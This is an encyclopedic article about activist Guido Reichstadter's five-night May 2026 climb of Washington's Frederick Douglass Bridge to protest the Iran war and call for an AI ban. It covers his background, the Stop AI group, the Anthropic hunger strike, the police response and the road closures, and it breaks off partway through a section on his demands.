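# The Frederick Douglass Bridge protest against the Iran war and AI development, May 2026

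## The protester, the bridge and the war before 1 May 2026

On 1 May 2026 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, climbed an arch of the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge in Washington, DC, and stayed there until the morning of 6 May. From the top he called for an end to the US war on Iran, the removal of the Trump administration through mass nonviolent action, and a permanent ban on the most advanced forms of artificial intelligence (AI). Washington police closed lanes and negotiated with him, Newsday (2026) reported, and charged him after he came down.

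### Early life and work

Most of what is public about Reichstadter's early life comes from him. He gave the fullest account to Democracy Now!, a left-leaning US news programme, the week after he came down. He grew up in a conservative evangelical Christian home and joined the Marines straight out of high school, which he attributes partly to that upbringing. At university he learned about the history of American military intervention and began to turn against it. In 2003, in the run-up to the invasion of Iraq, he refused to train or deploy, and told the Marines they could let him go or send him to jail. He says he resigned, but not on what terms. The programme's host called him a former reservist, which would explain how he could be liable for deployment while a student.

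He credits his religious upbringing with his refusal as well as his enlistment. He thinks it made him readier to say that something was wrong and act on it. He told Democracy Now! that the 2026 climb was the same kind of act.

In a video quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, he described himself as a father of two with master's degrees in mathematics and physics. Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, described him as the former owner of a jewellery business in Florida who had a 20-year career, and Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* also says he worked as a jeweller for 20 years. He may have had other work by the end of that time, since he told the Washington news site DCist (2022) that he was a contractor and could arrange his schedule around protests.

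He took up other causes before AI. In April 2022 he fasted for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* (2025). Two months later he was sleeping outside the Supreme Court in Washington.

### The bridge and the 2022 climb

The Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge carries South Capitol Street over the Anacostia River in the south of the city. It is a through arch bridge, meaning that its arches start below the road and rise above it. The highest point of its six arches is about 168 feet (51 metres) above the water. Nationals Park, the city's Major League Baseball stadium, is close by on the Capitol side of the river.

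Mayor Muriel Bowser opened the bridge in September 2021, and the Executive Office of the Mayor's *Mayor Bowser Celebrates Opening of the New Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge* (2021) describes it as the District's biggest infrastructure project in modern history. It replaced a 1950 swing bridge that had been named after the abolitionist Frederick Douglass since 1965. DCist put the new bridge's traffic at up to 77,000 commuters a day, but that figure appears to be old, because The Washington Times' *Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge* gives the same daily count for the swing bridge in 2007.

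Reichstadter first climbed the new bridge on Friday 24 June 2022, when it was nine months old. That day the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had made abortion a constitutional right. He started up at around 11 that morning, according to My9NJ's *Demonstrator who scaled Frederick Douglass Bridge*, carrying a flag and a large green banner. Green is the colour of the abortion rights movement in Latin America. His only bottle of water rolled out of his pack and off the bridge. He said the climb was easy and took about 15 minutes.

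He spent much of the next day and night streaming video to an audience of tens of thousands. One session lasted almost four hours and ranged from Latin American politics to the novels of Ursula K. Le Guin. At night he slept wrapped in the banner.

*Washingtonian* magazine's interview *DC's "Bridge Guy" Speaks!* (2026) wrongly places this climb after the leak of the court's draft opinion instead of after the final ruling. The draft leaked at the start of May 2022, more than seven weeks before the climb. DCist, My9NJ and NBC Washington's *Pro-Abortion-Rights Protester Slept on Frederick Douglass Bridge* all put the climb after the ruling, and Reichstadter posted from the arch on the day the court issued it. Dawson's *Father atop a DC bridge to protest Supreme Court* reports that he told a reporter at the time that he had gone up after a strong emotional reaction to the ruling.

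He probably stayed on the bridge for 28 hours, as DCist reported. The same article has him staying until the middle of Saturday morning, which would make it about 23 hours. But 28 hours from 11 a.m. on Friday is 3 p.m. on Saturday, which fits NBC Washington's report that he climbed down on Saturday afternoon.

He wanted Congress to protect abortion access in federal law. He thought little of protests where people hold a sign for a couple of hours and go home. He urged Americans to occupy the streets of Washington, New York, Chicago and Los Angeles and to bring the government and the economy to a halt without violence, because "this is what gives you a bargaining position". Such tactics are usually called nonviolent direct action, which means physically intervening, often unlawfully but without violence, instead of petitioning or voting. His 2026 demands concern a different cause but rest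 on the same idea.

The Washington Times (2026) found court records showing that he received a suspended sentence for the 2022 climb. The city's transport department responded to the climb by promising permanent security measures. From the arch, he had also announced that once out of jail he would start an organisation for disruptive, illegal, nonviolent protest in defence of abortion rights. Two years later he helped start a roughly similar organisation, but it focused on AI.

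### Stop AI

Reichstadter says he began worrying about AI about 25 years ago, when he first heard that people might one day build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. He told Democracy Now! that everyone thought at the time that AGI might be hundreds of years away. Researchers cut their estimates sharply after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022.

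Superintelligence, the stronger notion, means AI that far outperforms people in essentially every cognitive task. Some definitions are slightly less demanding. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence* defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

Campaigners and companies often blur the terms AGI and superintelligence. OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans" (quoted in KQED, 2025). Stop AI, the small San Francisco Bay Area group that Reichstadter helped to start, uses AGI in the same way in its written proposal, where it asks governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. The ban would therefore cover something close to superintelligence. The group gives human extinction and mass job loss as its main reasons. On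 the bridge, Reichstadter avoided the ambiguity by asking for a ban on both AGI and superintelligence.

The group grew out of a dispute over tactics. Reichstadter met Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician from Seattle, through Pause AI, a larger campaign that works within the law. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), the two men bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which Pause AI does not allow. Holly Elmore of Pause AI said in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that she "kicked them out."

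They also differed from Pause AI over the goal. Pause AI holds that nobody should build superintelligence until they can do it safely. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, a September 2025 interview, Reichstadter said Stop AI was founded on the principle that the technology is too dangerous ever to build.

Accounts of Reichstadter's role in the group vary, but "co-founder" is the best-supported description. Fortune credits him and Kirchner with launching Stop AI in 2024, as does Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, which traces the group to an informal "No AGI" hashtag on social media. Stop AI (2025) listed three co-founders in a July press release: Reichstadter, Kirchner and Derek Allen. Democracy Now! called Reichstadter both the founder and a co-founder in a single broadcast, while KQED called him a member and gave the title of co-founder only to Kirchner.

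It is less clear whether Reichstadter still belonged to Stop AI by May 2026. UnHerd reported that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes but kept up his ties. KQED was still calling him a member that December, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes him as currently affiliated. The difference may matter little in a group this small. Techdirt repeats a count of four full-time members in Oakland and about 15 part-time volunteers. Stop AI's best-known actions were blockades of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and Reichstadter still faced charges over them when he climbed the bridge.

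In November 2025 Stop AI announced that Kirchner had assaulted a fellow member, and that the group feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. He cut ties with the group and disappeared. Reichstadter had left three months earlier, according to UnHerd. Stop AI rejects violence, but the episode is one reason press coverage of the group has so often raised the question since then.

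Reichstadter says he moved to San Francisco in 2024 to start organising against AI, and UnHerd gives the same year. Zhou gives 2022, which is hard to believe because Reichstadter was living in Miami that June and ChatGPT did not come out until the end of November. He left two teenage children in Miami, and told KQED that he was away from them because he wanted to guarantee them a future.

Reporting on the protest, Newsday nonetheless called him "Florida-based", and WTOP's *Man comes down from DC's Frederick Douglass Bridge Wednesday, ending 6-day protest* (2026) called him a "Florida man". Zhou had described him as a San Francisco resident eight months earlier, and KQED had reported his move to Oakland. He most likely came from Florida and had been based in the Bay Area since 2024, though none of these reports says where he was living that spring. After the protest, he told *Washingtonian*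 that he planned to settle in the Washington area.

### The hunger strike at Anthropic

On 1 September 2025, within weeks of his reported exit from Stop AI, Reichstadter set up a folding chair and a sign outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. From then on he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes.

He sent Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, a letter through a security guard in the lobby, asking for a meeting. (The San Francisco Standard reports that he delivered it on the first day; Zhou says it was the second.) He told the Standard that he had three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to bring about an international agreement to halt the AI race, and that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* quotes him as saying on day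 nine that if Amodei would not stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face".

Reichstadter targeted Anthropic because it presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. Amodei had signed a public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Reichstadter argued that building AI was inconsistent with that belief. Futurism noted that the company had just raised about $13 billion to continue developing AI.

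Two men in London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, began fasting outside the offices of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a few days after Reichstadter began his fast. Trazzi stopped on medical advice after fainting. On a video call, Reichstadter gave Sheremet tips about supplements and told him the story of Sodom, which God agrees to spare if Abraham can find ten righteous people in it. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

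Two weeks in, the company had made no public response, and Reichstadter was promising to continue until Amodei agreed to see him. Amodei never did. Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days because, he told Gazetteer SF, his "body was beginning to shut down". The strike won none of its demands, but it brought him a level of news coverage that Stop AI rarely got. When the group held a press conference before a member's trial, only Gazetteer SF attended.

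### The war with Iran

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran (Oriental Institute, *Kevin Schwartz writes about Washington's long road to war with Iran*, 2026). One strike that day hit an Iranian elementary school and killed about 175 people, according to DW's *Iran war* (2026). Reichstadter later named the dead schoolchildren as his reason for acting. Iran struck back at Israel, Gulf states and US bases in the region, and all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed before the war. By the end of March, the war had killed thousands of people and displaced millions. On 1 April, President Trump promised two or three more weeks of heavy strikes, while China was pressing for a ceasefire. On 2 May, Common Dreams described the war as continuing in its third month, with a US naval blockade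 of Iran now part of it. The report mentioned no ceasefire, but a blockade can continue after the bombing stops, so it is unclear from the report whether the two sides were still firing on each other when Reichstadter climbed the bridge on 1 May.

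## The climb and five nights on the arch

### Friday and Saturday

Reichstadter climbed the bridge on the afternoon of Friday 1 May, but accounts of the hour differ. A news report with no byline, reprinted in the activist newsletter *The Nuclear Resister* alongside TRT World's *Anti-war activist arrested after six days on top of 168’ bridge* (2026), says he set off shortly before 2 p.m. Police spotted him at the top shortly after 3 p.m., according to The Washington Times (2026). WTOP's *South Capitol Street reopens; ‘barricade situation’ remains* (2026) cites his post on X for an arrival time of around 3:30 p.m., though that may be when he posted. Fox News' *DC bridge protester reveals reason behind his 24-hour occupation* says he climbed on Friday night, which must be wrong because he had already disrupted the afternoon rush hour.

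Ford Fischer, a documentary filmmaker whom Reichstadter had contacted beforehand, posted video of the climb. At the top, Reichstadter strapped down a small tent and unrolled a long black banner with no words on it. He later said it stood for the "shame and grief" of people the war had made complicit, Common Dreams reported. Marideth Sandler, who lives near the bridge, told WTOP that she first noticed fire engines and stopped traffic, then a black ribbon blowing in the breeze, then police boats. She could see the man on the arch only after fetching a long camera lens.

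Early on, he posted a photograph online from the arch with the words "End the wars", "Bring down the Trump regime" and "Stop AI". He posted a longer statement roughly 90 minutes after he got onto the arch, according to The Washington Times (2026). In it he called on Americans to end the war and remove the administration through "mass nonviolent direct action and non-cooperation". Non-cooperation means collectively withdrawing the work, obedience or support that a government depends on. He also warned that the world was close to a point of no return on AI, and gave this as his reason for wanting a permanent ban.

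He gave Al Jazeera a video interview that day and spent his first night on the arch with fireworks from a Nationals game overhead. On Saturday he posted a picture of the sunrise, then told Fox News by video that he planned to stay "until the war is ended". He gave another reporter a shorter estimate, "for a few days at least", according to Common Dreams' *The World Is Proud of You, Guido* (2026). By then he had run out of food or was about to.

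### Sunday to Wednesday

On Sunday morning, after his second night in the tent, he was still holding out for all his demands. FOX 5 DC's *Frederick Douglass Bridge standoff enters Day 3 prompting traffic warnings* listed an end to the war and a global ban on AI among his conditions for leaving.

By that night he had changed his mind. At 10:32 p.m. he thanked his supporters on X and wrote that he would "soon be leaving the bridge" (Small, 2026, *Florida man says he plans to come down*). He described his purpose as fulfilling a "duty to the truth" (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Protester who has been on Frederick Douglass bridge for four days*), which he saw as a duty to call on Americans to use their power of collective nonviolent action. Democracy Now! later read out an undated post in which he wrote that "one man on a bridge is relatively powerless", but that a mass withdrawal of obedience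 could bring down the government and end its wars. This is probably the same message, because both extracts contain the phrase "for the sake of the world".

"Soon" turned out to mean about two and a half days. On Monday, supporters from the anti-war group CODEPINK came to the foot of the bridge, and he spoke by phone with them and with Alan Etter of WTOP. He told them he had considered climbing down that day but had found a way to charge his phone. He was out of water by then. "I've got the stamina to stay up here a bit longer," he said, guessing that he would stay one more day (Small, 2026, *Florida man says he may stay on DC’s Frederick Douglass Bridge*). Common Dreams quoted him as saying "possibly another day or two".

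On Monday he also posted an explanation of why the war was still going on. He blamed Congress for refusing to assert its constitutional power, and most Americans for submitting without "effective civil resistance".

Early on Tuesday he told WUSA, a local television station, that he would stay another night, The Washington Times (2026) reported. He later gave a Zoom interview to TRT World, the English-language channel of Turkey's state broadcaster. That evening he posted: "My water ran out Sunday & I'm heading down in the morning." He expected to go to jail for a while and planned to hand his account to someone else. The post ended "End the Wars! Stop AI! Free DC!", according to the Washington Examiner's *Frederick Douglass bridge protester climbs down after five days in the sky* (2026).

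A heavy rainstorm hit on Wednesday. Reichstadter put off leaving to speak to Democracy Now! from the arch, but the wind was too strong for usable audio. He packed up his belongings, walked part of the way down, and stepped into a fire truck's basket that crews had raised to meet him. WTOP (2026) reports that he left the top just before 9:30 a.m. The protest was over by about 9:33, according to a police alert cited by The Washington Times (2026), which misprints the day as Monday.

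First responders appeared to restrain his hands as he stepped into the basket. An ambulance took him to hospital for a check, though the fire department did not believe he was injured. Police charged him with three offences.

### Food, water and sleep

Reichstadter carried up very little. His food, dried cranberries and Chex Mix, lasted less than a day, and he seems to have eaten nothing for the remaining four days. He told Washingtonian that his 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic had already accustomed him to physical discomfort, although he had water and supplements during that strike. In jail after the descent, he ate as many bologna sandwiches as the officers would give him.

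Water was the more serious problem, and it is unclear when he ran out. He wrote in his farewell post that it was Sunday, but Common Dreams reported Monday afternoon and The Washington Times reported Monday. Sunday is more likely, because the date comes from him and because reporters who heard on Monday that he had no water could easily have assumed it ran out that day. If he was right, he went between two and a half and three and a half days without a water supply, which is dangerously long even in cool weather. It rained while he was up there, but none of the reports mentions whether he drank any of the rain. The National's *Anti-war protester comes down from US bridge after five days* (2026) describes him as apparently in good health when he reached the ground, which is a little surprising if he had drunk nothing since Sunday.

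He also used the tent as a sleeping bag on cold nights. He slept little, in winds of nearly 20 miles (32 km) per hour, while police addressed him through a megaphone. He used trash bags as a toilet and urinated into his empty water bottles.

### The phone

Reichstadter was alone at the top of the arch with a banner that had no writing on it, so people passing by could not read signs or ask a protester what was going on, as they usually can at a march or sit-in. Sandler could see from her window that something was happening, but she could not have known from the view that it concerned Iran or AI. Almost everything the public learned about his demands during those five days came through his phone or from what he had told Fischer before the climb.

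He used his phone to post on X, send photographs of his camp and give interviews to Al Jazeera, Fox News, WTOP, WUSA and TRT World. GB News' *Anti-Iran war activist STILL atop iconic Washington bridge demanding revolution* covered the protest in live updates and described him talking into the phone's camera. Even the supporters standing below him on Monday had to phone him to talk. He had relied on his phone the same way during the 2022 climb.

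The battery therefore limited the protest much as the water did. FOX 5 DC's *Protester comes down from Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge after nearly a week* reported that he told a follower he had brought a charger. By Monday the phone was nearly dead anyway. Fischer wrote that Reichstadter then "managed to get something working", without saying what.

He thought about leaving when his phone was failing and decided to stay once he could charge it, although he still had nothing to drink. Without the phone, he would still have been a problem for the police, but he would have had no way to make his case. He stayed for the last hour or so, in the rain, because he was waiting to do one more interview by phone.

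### Five days or six

He was on the arch for about 114 hours, or four days and 18 hours, from about 3:30 p.m. on Friday to about 9:30 a.m. on Wednesday. Counting from when he reportedly set off, shortly before 2 p.m., adds about an hour and a half. Either total is a little under five days and roughly four times as long as his 28 hours in 2022.

He spent five nights on the arch, from 1 May to 6 May. Because his stay touched six calendar dates, outlets could describe it as either "five days" or "six days". The Associated Press' *Protester comes down from atop Washington bridge ending 5-day stand against AI* (2026) gives five days, but the Associated Press captions on the photographs that ran with it call it a "6-day protest". Koch (2026), in *Anti-war protester hauled down from 168-foot DC bridge after 6-day stunt*, also used six. Democracy Now! opened its segment with "over five days", which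 is slightly too long, and closed it with "four days and five nights", the most accurate short version.

### Whether he planned it

Reichstadter told Washingtonian that the climb was not premeditated. He described it as an emotional reaction to an event on the dangers of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted on Capitol Hill that week. He also told Fox News that he works "as the spirit moves me".

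He must have planned the climb at least in part. He arrived with a tent, a banner, a charger, trash bags and a T-shirt with an anti-war slogan ("NO WAR" in one Common Dreams article, "END WAR" in another), and he had arranged for a filmmaker to know about the climb in advance. In the same Fox News interview he said that from the first day of the bombing "I knew I was going to do something". He said much the same in a phone call on Monday evening, when he traced the decision to the news, two months before the climb, of the children killed at the school in Minab.

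The date might also suggest planning, since 1 May is May Day, the traditional day of workers' protests. The Washington Times reported that he meant the protest to coincide with it, but Fox News reported that he did not claim to be part of the city's May Day demonstrations. He could have chosen the day for its symbolism without joining another event, or the Sanders talk could have happened to fall in the same week.

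Some evidence also supports his version. Someone who had spent weeks preparing to stay until a war ended would probably have packed more than a day's snacks and certainly more water, particularly after running short of it on the same bridge in 2022. He was also due in court in San Francisco on 5 May over his AI protests and missed the date because he was still on the arch. This evidence is not conclusive, because he was used to fasting and had often been willing to accept legal trouble.

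The two accounts are consistent if he had wanted to do something about the war since February and the talk pushed him into acting. He would then have had perhaps a day or two to gather his things and call Fischer. Acting that quickly would also match 2022, when he took a banner up on the day of the ruling. "Not premeditated" fairly describes the timing, but it is too strong for the whole act.

### Why he came down

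The war had not ended when Reichstadter left the bridge. "The war is still going on," he told Washingtonian. Koch contrasted the descent with Reichstadter's earlier plan to stay until the war was over, and Reichstadter did appear to have given up.

But the vow may have been less firm than it sounds. Fox News quoted only part of his sentence, "until the war is ended". FOX 5 DC's Sunday report may not be independent confirmation, because the station's later coverage drew on the Fox News interview. When Fox News asked whether he would keep protesting if Congress approved the war, he said that it depended on the particulars. That same weekend, he told someone else that he expected to stay for a few days.

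He has given more than one reason for leaving. In his farewell post, he said it was a lack of water. This is believable, but it cannot be the only reason, because he had no water on Monday either and chose to stay. Thirst would have kept him from staying indefinitely, but it does not explain why he had announced his departure on Sunday night. He did so in a message about duty and collective power, and the published extracts do not mention water.

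Afterwards he told Washingtonian that rain and wind had forced him down earlier than planned. The weather hastened his descent by a few hours at most, since he had announced on Tuesday evening that he would leave in the morning. Because he came down early, he missed the interview with Democracy Now!.

He says local community leaders talked him down in 2022 by telling him how badly he had disrupted traffic. He has not described a similar appeal in 2026, and it would have been weaker then because police had reopened most of the lanes by Friday night.

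Most likely, he felt by Sunday night that he had said what he came to say, but then decided to stay as long as he could stand it because he had a working phone and supporters had arrived. He stayed until Wednesday. Leaving while the war continued was consistent with his view of how wars end. In his statements he mainly called on the public to act, and he had written that one man on a bridge could do little alone. When Democracy Now! asked whether the protest had succeeded, he answered that "even just trying to do it is the success". By that standard, his success depended little on how long he stayed.

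## Police negotiation, road closures and the bridge's security

### What "barricade situation" means

Washington's Metropolitan Police Department treated the protest throughout as a "barricade situation," a police term for when a person has taken up a position and will not leave it. According to FOX 5 DC's *Person on Frederick Douglass Bridge, bridge close as police respond*, the department used the term in its first statement on Friday, before it had identified the climber or given a motive. After Reichstadter came down on Wednesday, a police spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that "the barricade situation has concluded."

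A Metropolitan Police Department general order, a standing instruction to the whole force, set the rules for such incidents. The department lists it as "Barricade/Hostage Situations and Other Unusual Incidents", dated 15 February 2011. Hoodline's *Northeast DC Block Locked Down In Providence Street Barricade Drama* (2026), a local news article about an unrelated incident that March, paraphrases the department's definition of such an incident as one in which a person resists arrest by taking refuge and threatening deadly force. Negotiators and the Emergency Response Team, the department's tactical unit, are supposed to respond. The commander on the scene has to set up an inner and an outer perimeter and use both tactical containment and negotiation to end the incident peacefully.

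Reichstadter met about half of that definition. He went where police could not easily reach him and refused to leave, but he threatened nobody, and none of the coverage mentions a weapon. The definition fits much better with a February 2024 case described in DC Witness' *MPD Arrests Gunman After Hours-Long Barricade*. Officers went to a house in Southeast Washington with an arrest warrant for animal cruelty. The suspect shot three of them through the door, shut himself in and kept firing occasionally until the Emergency Response Team negotiated his surrender.

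Police may still have been following their own rules on the bridge. Hoodline labels its article as AI-assisted, and a paraphrase could easily have narrowed the definition. The order's title also covers "other unusual incidents", which would fit a man in a tent on top of an arch.

Other police bodies define the term more loosely. *Barricaded Individuals*, from the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), requires only that someone has taken a position that police cannot immediately reach and is refusing orders to come out. Reichstadter fits that definition. Some forces also put dangerous cases in a separate category. *Hostage Barricade Incidents* (2025), a policy of the neighbouring Maryland-National Capital Park Police, has one for the "armed criminal barricaded suspect".

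The label "barricade situation" was useful because it brought negotiators to the bridge, but it was also misleading. Anyone who saw only those words in a traffic alert could have pictured a gunman or a man piling up objects in the road.

A later version of the Metropolitan Police Department's list of orders omits the 2011 order and includes a new one, "Critical Incidents and Unusual Events", dated 8 June 2026, which probably replaced it. The protest a month earlier is unlikely to be the reason. Old orders on bomb threats, hazardous materials and incident command are also missing from the later list, so the department seems to have been merging its emergency rules.

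### Who came to the bridge

Police negotiators arrived on Friday afternoon and were still trying to talk Reichstadter down on Tuesday evening. The fire department sent a high-angle rescue team, which reaches people in steep or vertical places, usually with ropes. Small reports that the team worked with the police from Friday onwards. FOX 5 DC reported that rescue crews and negotiators were on standby below the arch on Sunday. A resident saw police boats on the first day, presumably there in case Reichstadter fell into the river, although a fall from 168 feet would very probably have killed him.

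News reports on the bridge protest do not mention tactical officers. Negotiators may have come without them, but in Washington the two groups normally work together. *Talking Him Down*, an older Police Magazine profile of the department's negotiators, describes a unit of eight officers, a sergeant and a lieutenant that was part of the Emergency Response Team and trained with its tactical officers.

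The profile also describes one of the unit's cases, which shows how little of the usual method was available on the bridge. A man who had fired at an officer was hiding in his mother's apartment. Negotiators had the phone company take over the line so he could speak only to them. They learned his street name from background checks and used it to start a conversation. Over about two hours they built some trust, and he agreed to come out. He panicked when he saw armed officers in black, and the negotiators had to start again, but he surrendered in just under three hours.

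Reichstadter could phone journalists and supporters, so the police were not his only contact, and they had little to offer him. Police can assure a man hiding from arrest that nobody will shoot him if he surrenders, but Reichstadter expected to go to jail and was asking for the end of a war, which they could not give him. Water might have been a bargaining point after he ran out, but it is not known whether negotiators offered him any.

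They spoke to him through a megaphone, but what they said is not public either. There is little sign that they shortened the protest, which went on for more than two days after he announced he would leave.

### The closures day by day

The bridge has three traffic lanes in each direction. Inbound lanes run north towards the Capitol and the ballpark. Police closed all six lanes on Friday and reopened them in stages:

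| Time | Inbound lanes open | Outbound lanes open |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 1 May, from about 3:30 p.m. | 0 | 0 |
| Friday night and Saturday 2 May | 1 | 3 |
| Sunday 3 May | 1 | Probably 3 (one report has 1) |
| Monday 4 May, until about 10 a.m. | 1 | 3 |
| Monday 4 May, after about 10 a.m. | Probably 3 | 3 |
| Tuesday 5 May | 3 | 3 |
| Wednesday 6 May, for about 30 minutes | 0 | 0 |

NBC Washington's *Protester scales Douglass Bridge, sparking rush hour shutdown* reported that Friday's closure began at about 3:30 p.m., just before the evening rush, with the Nationals due to play nearby at 6:45. By Saturday, all the outbound lanes had reopened, but only one inbound lane was open (WTOP, 2026).

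Accounts differ on how many lanes were open on Sunday. WCBM's *Man still on DC bridge as traffic builds for Nationals game* cited officials as saying that one lane was open in each direction ahead of a 1:35 p.m. game. That would be two of the six lanes, but FOX 5 DC reported that most lanes had reopened. FOX 5 DC is more likely to be right, because parts of the WCBM report were out of date. It said the authorities had not confirmed who the man was, although police had told WTOP by Saturday that he was the 2022 climber. The lane count may have been out of date too.

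Monday is more confusing because Small contradicts himself within one paragraph. He writes that South Capitol Street "fully reopened after 10 a.m.", but then lists three outbound lanes and only one inbound lane as open. An earlier version of his article has the same problem, but it places the single inbound lane on "Monday morning" and the return of all traffic later. FOX 5 DC's *Frederick Douglass Bridge standoff enters day 4; traffic delays expected* also reports that two of the three northbound lanes were blocked that day, but doesn't give an hour. The most likely explanation is that police kept two inbound lanes closed through the morning rush and opened them after 10 a.m., and that WTOP updated one sentence but not the next.

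Tuesday's reports support this. In FOX 5 DC's *Protester remains on Frederick Douglass Bridge Tuesday as delays continue*, which accompanied a segment from the station's 4 a.m. programme, police said that the vehicle lanes "remain open" in both directions. The lanes must have opened on Monday or overnight. Only the pedestrian walkway, closed on Monday, was still shut, and officers were directing drivers through the area.

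The Washington Examiner reported that police closed the whole bridge for about half an hour on Wednesday while crews brought Reichstadter down. He reached the ground at around 9:30 a.m., so the closure would have overlapped with the end of the morning rush.

### How much of the disruption was the protester's doing

Every closure was a police decision in the sense that Reichstadter was never in the road and traffic could pass underneath him. On Tuesday, traffic used all six lanes while he was still on the arch with his tent and banner.

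But some of those decisions were hard to avoid. On Friday afternoon, an unidentified person was high above a busy road, and officers could not know at first whether he meant to jump or what he was carrying. Even a careful protester can drop things, and Reichstadter's water bottle had rolled off the bridge in 2022. Emergency vehicles also needed somewhere to park. Almost any police force would have stopped traffic at that point, and Reichstadter knew that from experience. He bears most of the responsibility for the disruption to Friday's rush hour, and for the half hour on Wednesday when crews needed the road to get him down.

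He is less clearly responsible for the two inbound lanes that police kept closed over the weekend. The danger from falling objects was no smaller on Tuesday than on Saturday, yet by Tuesday police allowed cars under the arch. They have not explained the change. The rescue crews waiting below may have needed the lanes for their vehicles, or commanders may have become less worried after several days without incident. The closure left drivers entering the city with one lane out of three on Monday morning. Police could probably have opened the other two sooner, since they opened them a few hours later even though nothing about the protest had changed.

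The bridge was fully closed for only a small part of the protest. If police reopened most lanes before midnight on Friday, the two full closures totaled at most nine of the about 114 hours the protester spent on the arch. None of the reports measures how long drivers were delayed.

### Waiting or removing him by force

Police waited for Reichstadter to come down rather than sending people up to get him. They have not publicly explained why. During the protest, they said only that negotiators were working to resolve the situation.

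The Metropolitan Police Department's *Use of Force* (2023), an order updated in 2024, requires officers to minimise force and keep it proportional to the threat they face. A department training text, also titled *Use of Force* (2025), defines de-escalation as stabilising a situation so that officers have more time, options and resources to resolve it with less force or none. Reichstadter posed almost no threat to anyone unless he fell, and force would have made a fall more likely. Rescuers can secure a willing person to a rope fairly safely, but trying to secure someone who resists on a steel arch in wind could kill both him and the rescuer.

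Policies elsewhere set out the case for patience more fully. The New Jersey Attorney General's *Barricaded Individuals* (2025) calls time "a critical ally" of officers who want a peaceful end, because the first few minutes are often the most volatile. It tells officers not to rush an incident if they can slow it down without putting people in immediate danger. Madison Police Department's *Barricaded Person Incidents* (2025), a Wisconsin policy, goes further and says it may be best for police to stand down altogether where there is no crime, or no real risk of death or serious injury. Washington police could hardly have stood down, since Reichstadter was breaking the law and could have died. But they could keep a rescue team in place and let him decide when to leave, which is roughly what they did.

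Waiting was also dangerous, mostly for the protester. Dehydration causes dizziness and weakness, and he eventually had to walk down part of a wet arch in a strong wind, probably after more than two days without a water supply. The descent may have been the riskiest part of the protest. If he had collapsed at the top, the rescue team would have had to go up anyway, in worse conditions than on Friday.

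Waiting also tied up negotiators and a specialist rescue team for five days, and future protesters may have learned from it that police will let them stay. These drawbacks do not come close to justifying a struggle 168 feet up over nonviolent offences. The protester came down with no reported injury to anyone, and most traffic had been moving since the first night.

### The response in 2022

The city kept the bridge closed longer in 2022, even though that protest lasted only 28 hours. On the day of the climb, the District Department of Transportation's *Frederick Douglas Memorial Bridge Temporarily Shut Down* (2022) announced a complete closure "until further notice", citing safety concerns about the protest. Traffic officers directed drivers to other routes. The next day, the department's *Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge Reopens to Traffic* (2022) announced that all lanes were back in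 normal operation but didn't say what time they had reopened. NBC Washington recalled "extended closures" that ran overnight. If the bridge stayed shut until Reichstadter climbed down that Saturday afternoon, the closure lasted about a day.

In 2026, by contrast, police had traffic moving under him within hours, plausibly because they knew who he was. They had established by Saturday that he was the same man, and he had come down peacefully the first time. They might have kept the bridge shut much longer for a climber they didn't know.

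### Security measures on the arches

The District's transportation department never installed the permanent security measures it had promised after the 2022 climb. On the day Reichstadter climbed the bridge again, almost four years later, a spokesman told WTOP that the department "couldn't find anything safe that wouldn't create issues for the bridge."

The spokesman did not describe the options the department had considered, or say whether the "issues" concerned the bridge's structure, maintenance or appearance. The arches rise from below the road and pass close to it, so a fence or a collar of spikes would have to stop climbers without injuring them, while still letting inspectors through.

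The explanation is less convincing as a reason for doing nothing. Cameras with an alarm, or occasional patrols, would put little or no strain on the bridge. They might not have stopped Reichstadter, who took only about 15 minutes to climb it in 2022. But police reportedly noticed him in 2026 only once he was at the top, and an earlier warning might have let officers reach him near the road, where stopping him would have been far safer.

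The transportation department does not appear to have announced any new decision since May 2026. As far as is publicly known, the arches are as easy to climb as when the bridge opened.

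## The demand to end the war, and the part AI played in it

### What he asked for

In his first video from the arch, Reichstadter called the war on Iran illegal and asked Americans to end it immediately. In a second, which Common Dreams quoted, he said the government was committing "acts of mass murder in my name" and that he refused to be complicit. He thought many millions of Americans rejected the war in principle but had not done enough to stop it. He wanted them to remove the Trump administration through mass non-cooperation.

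Reichstadter also told Fox News that Congress should "grow a spine and do its job" by asserting its authority over declarations of war. This was a much more modest demand than removing the administration, since Congress could do it and leave Trump in office. In his statements from the bridge, Reichstadter did not explain how non-cooperation would remove the administration, or say whether he expected Trump to resign or Congress to impeach him. Many opponents of the war would object to forcing out Trump, who won the 2024 election, in a way that bypassed the Constitution.

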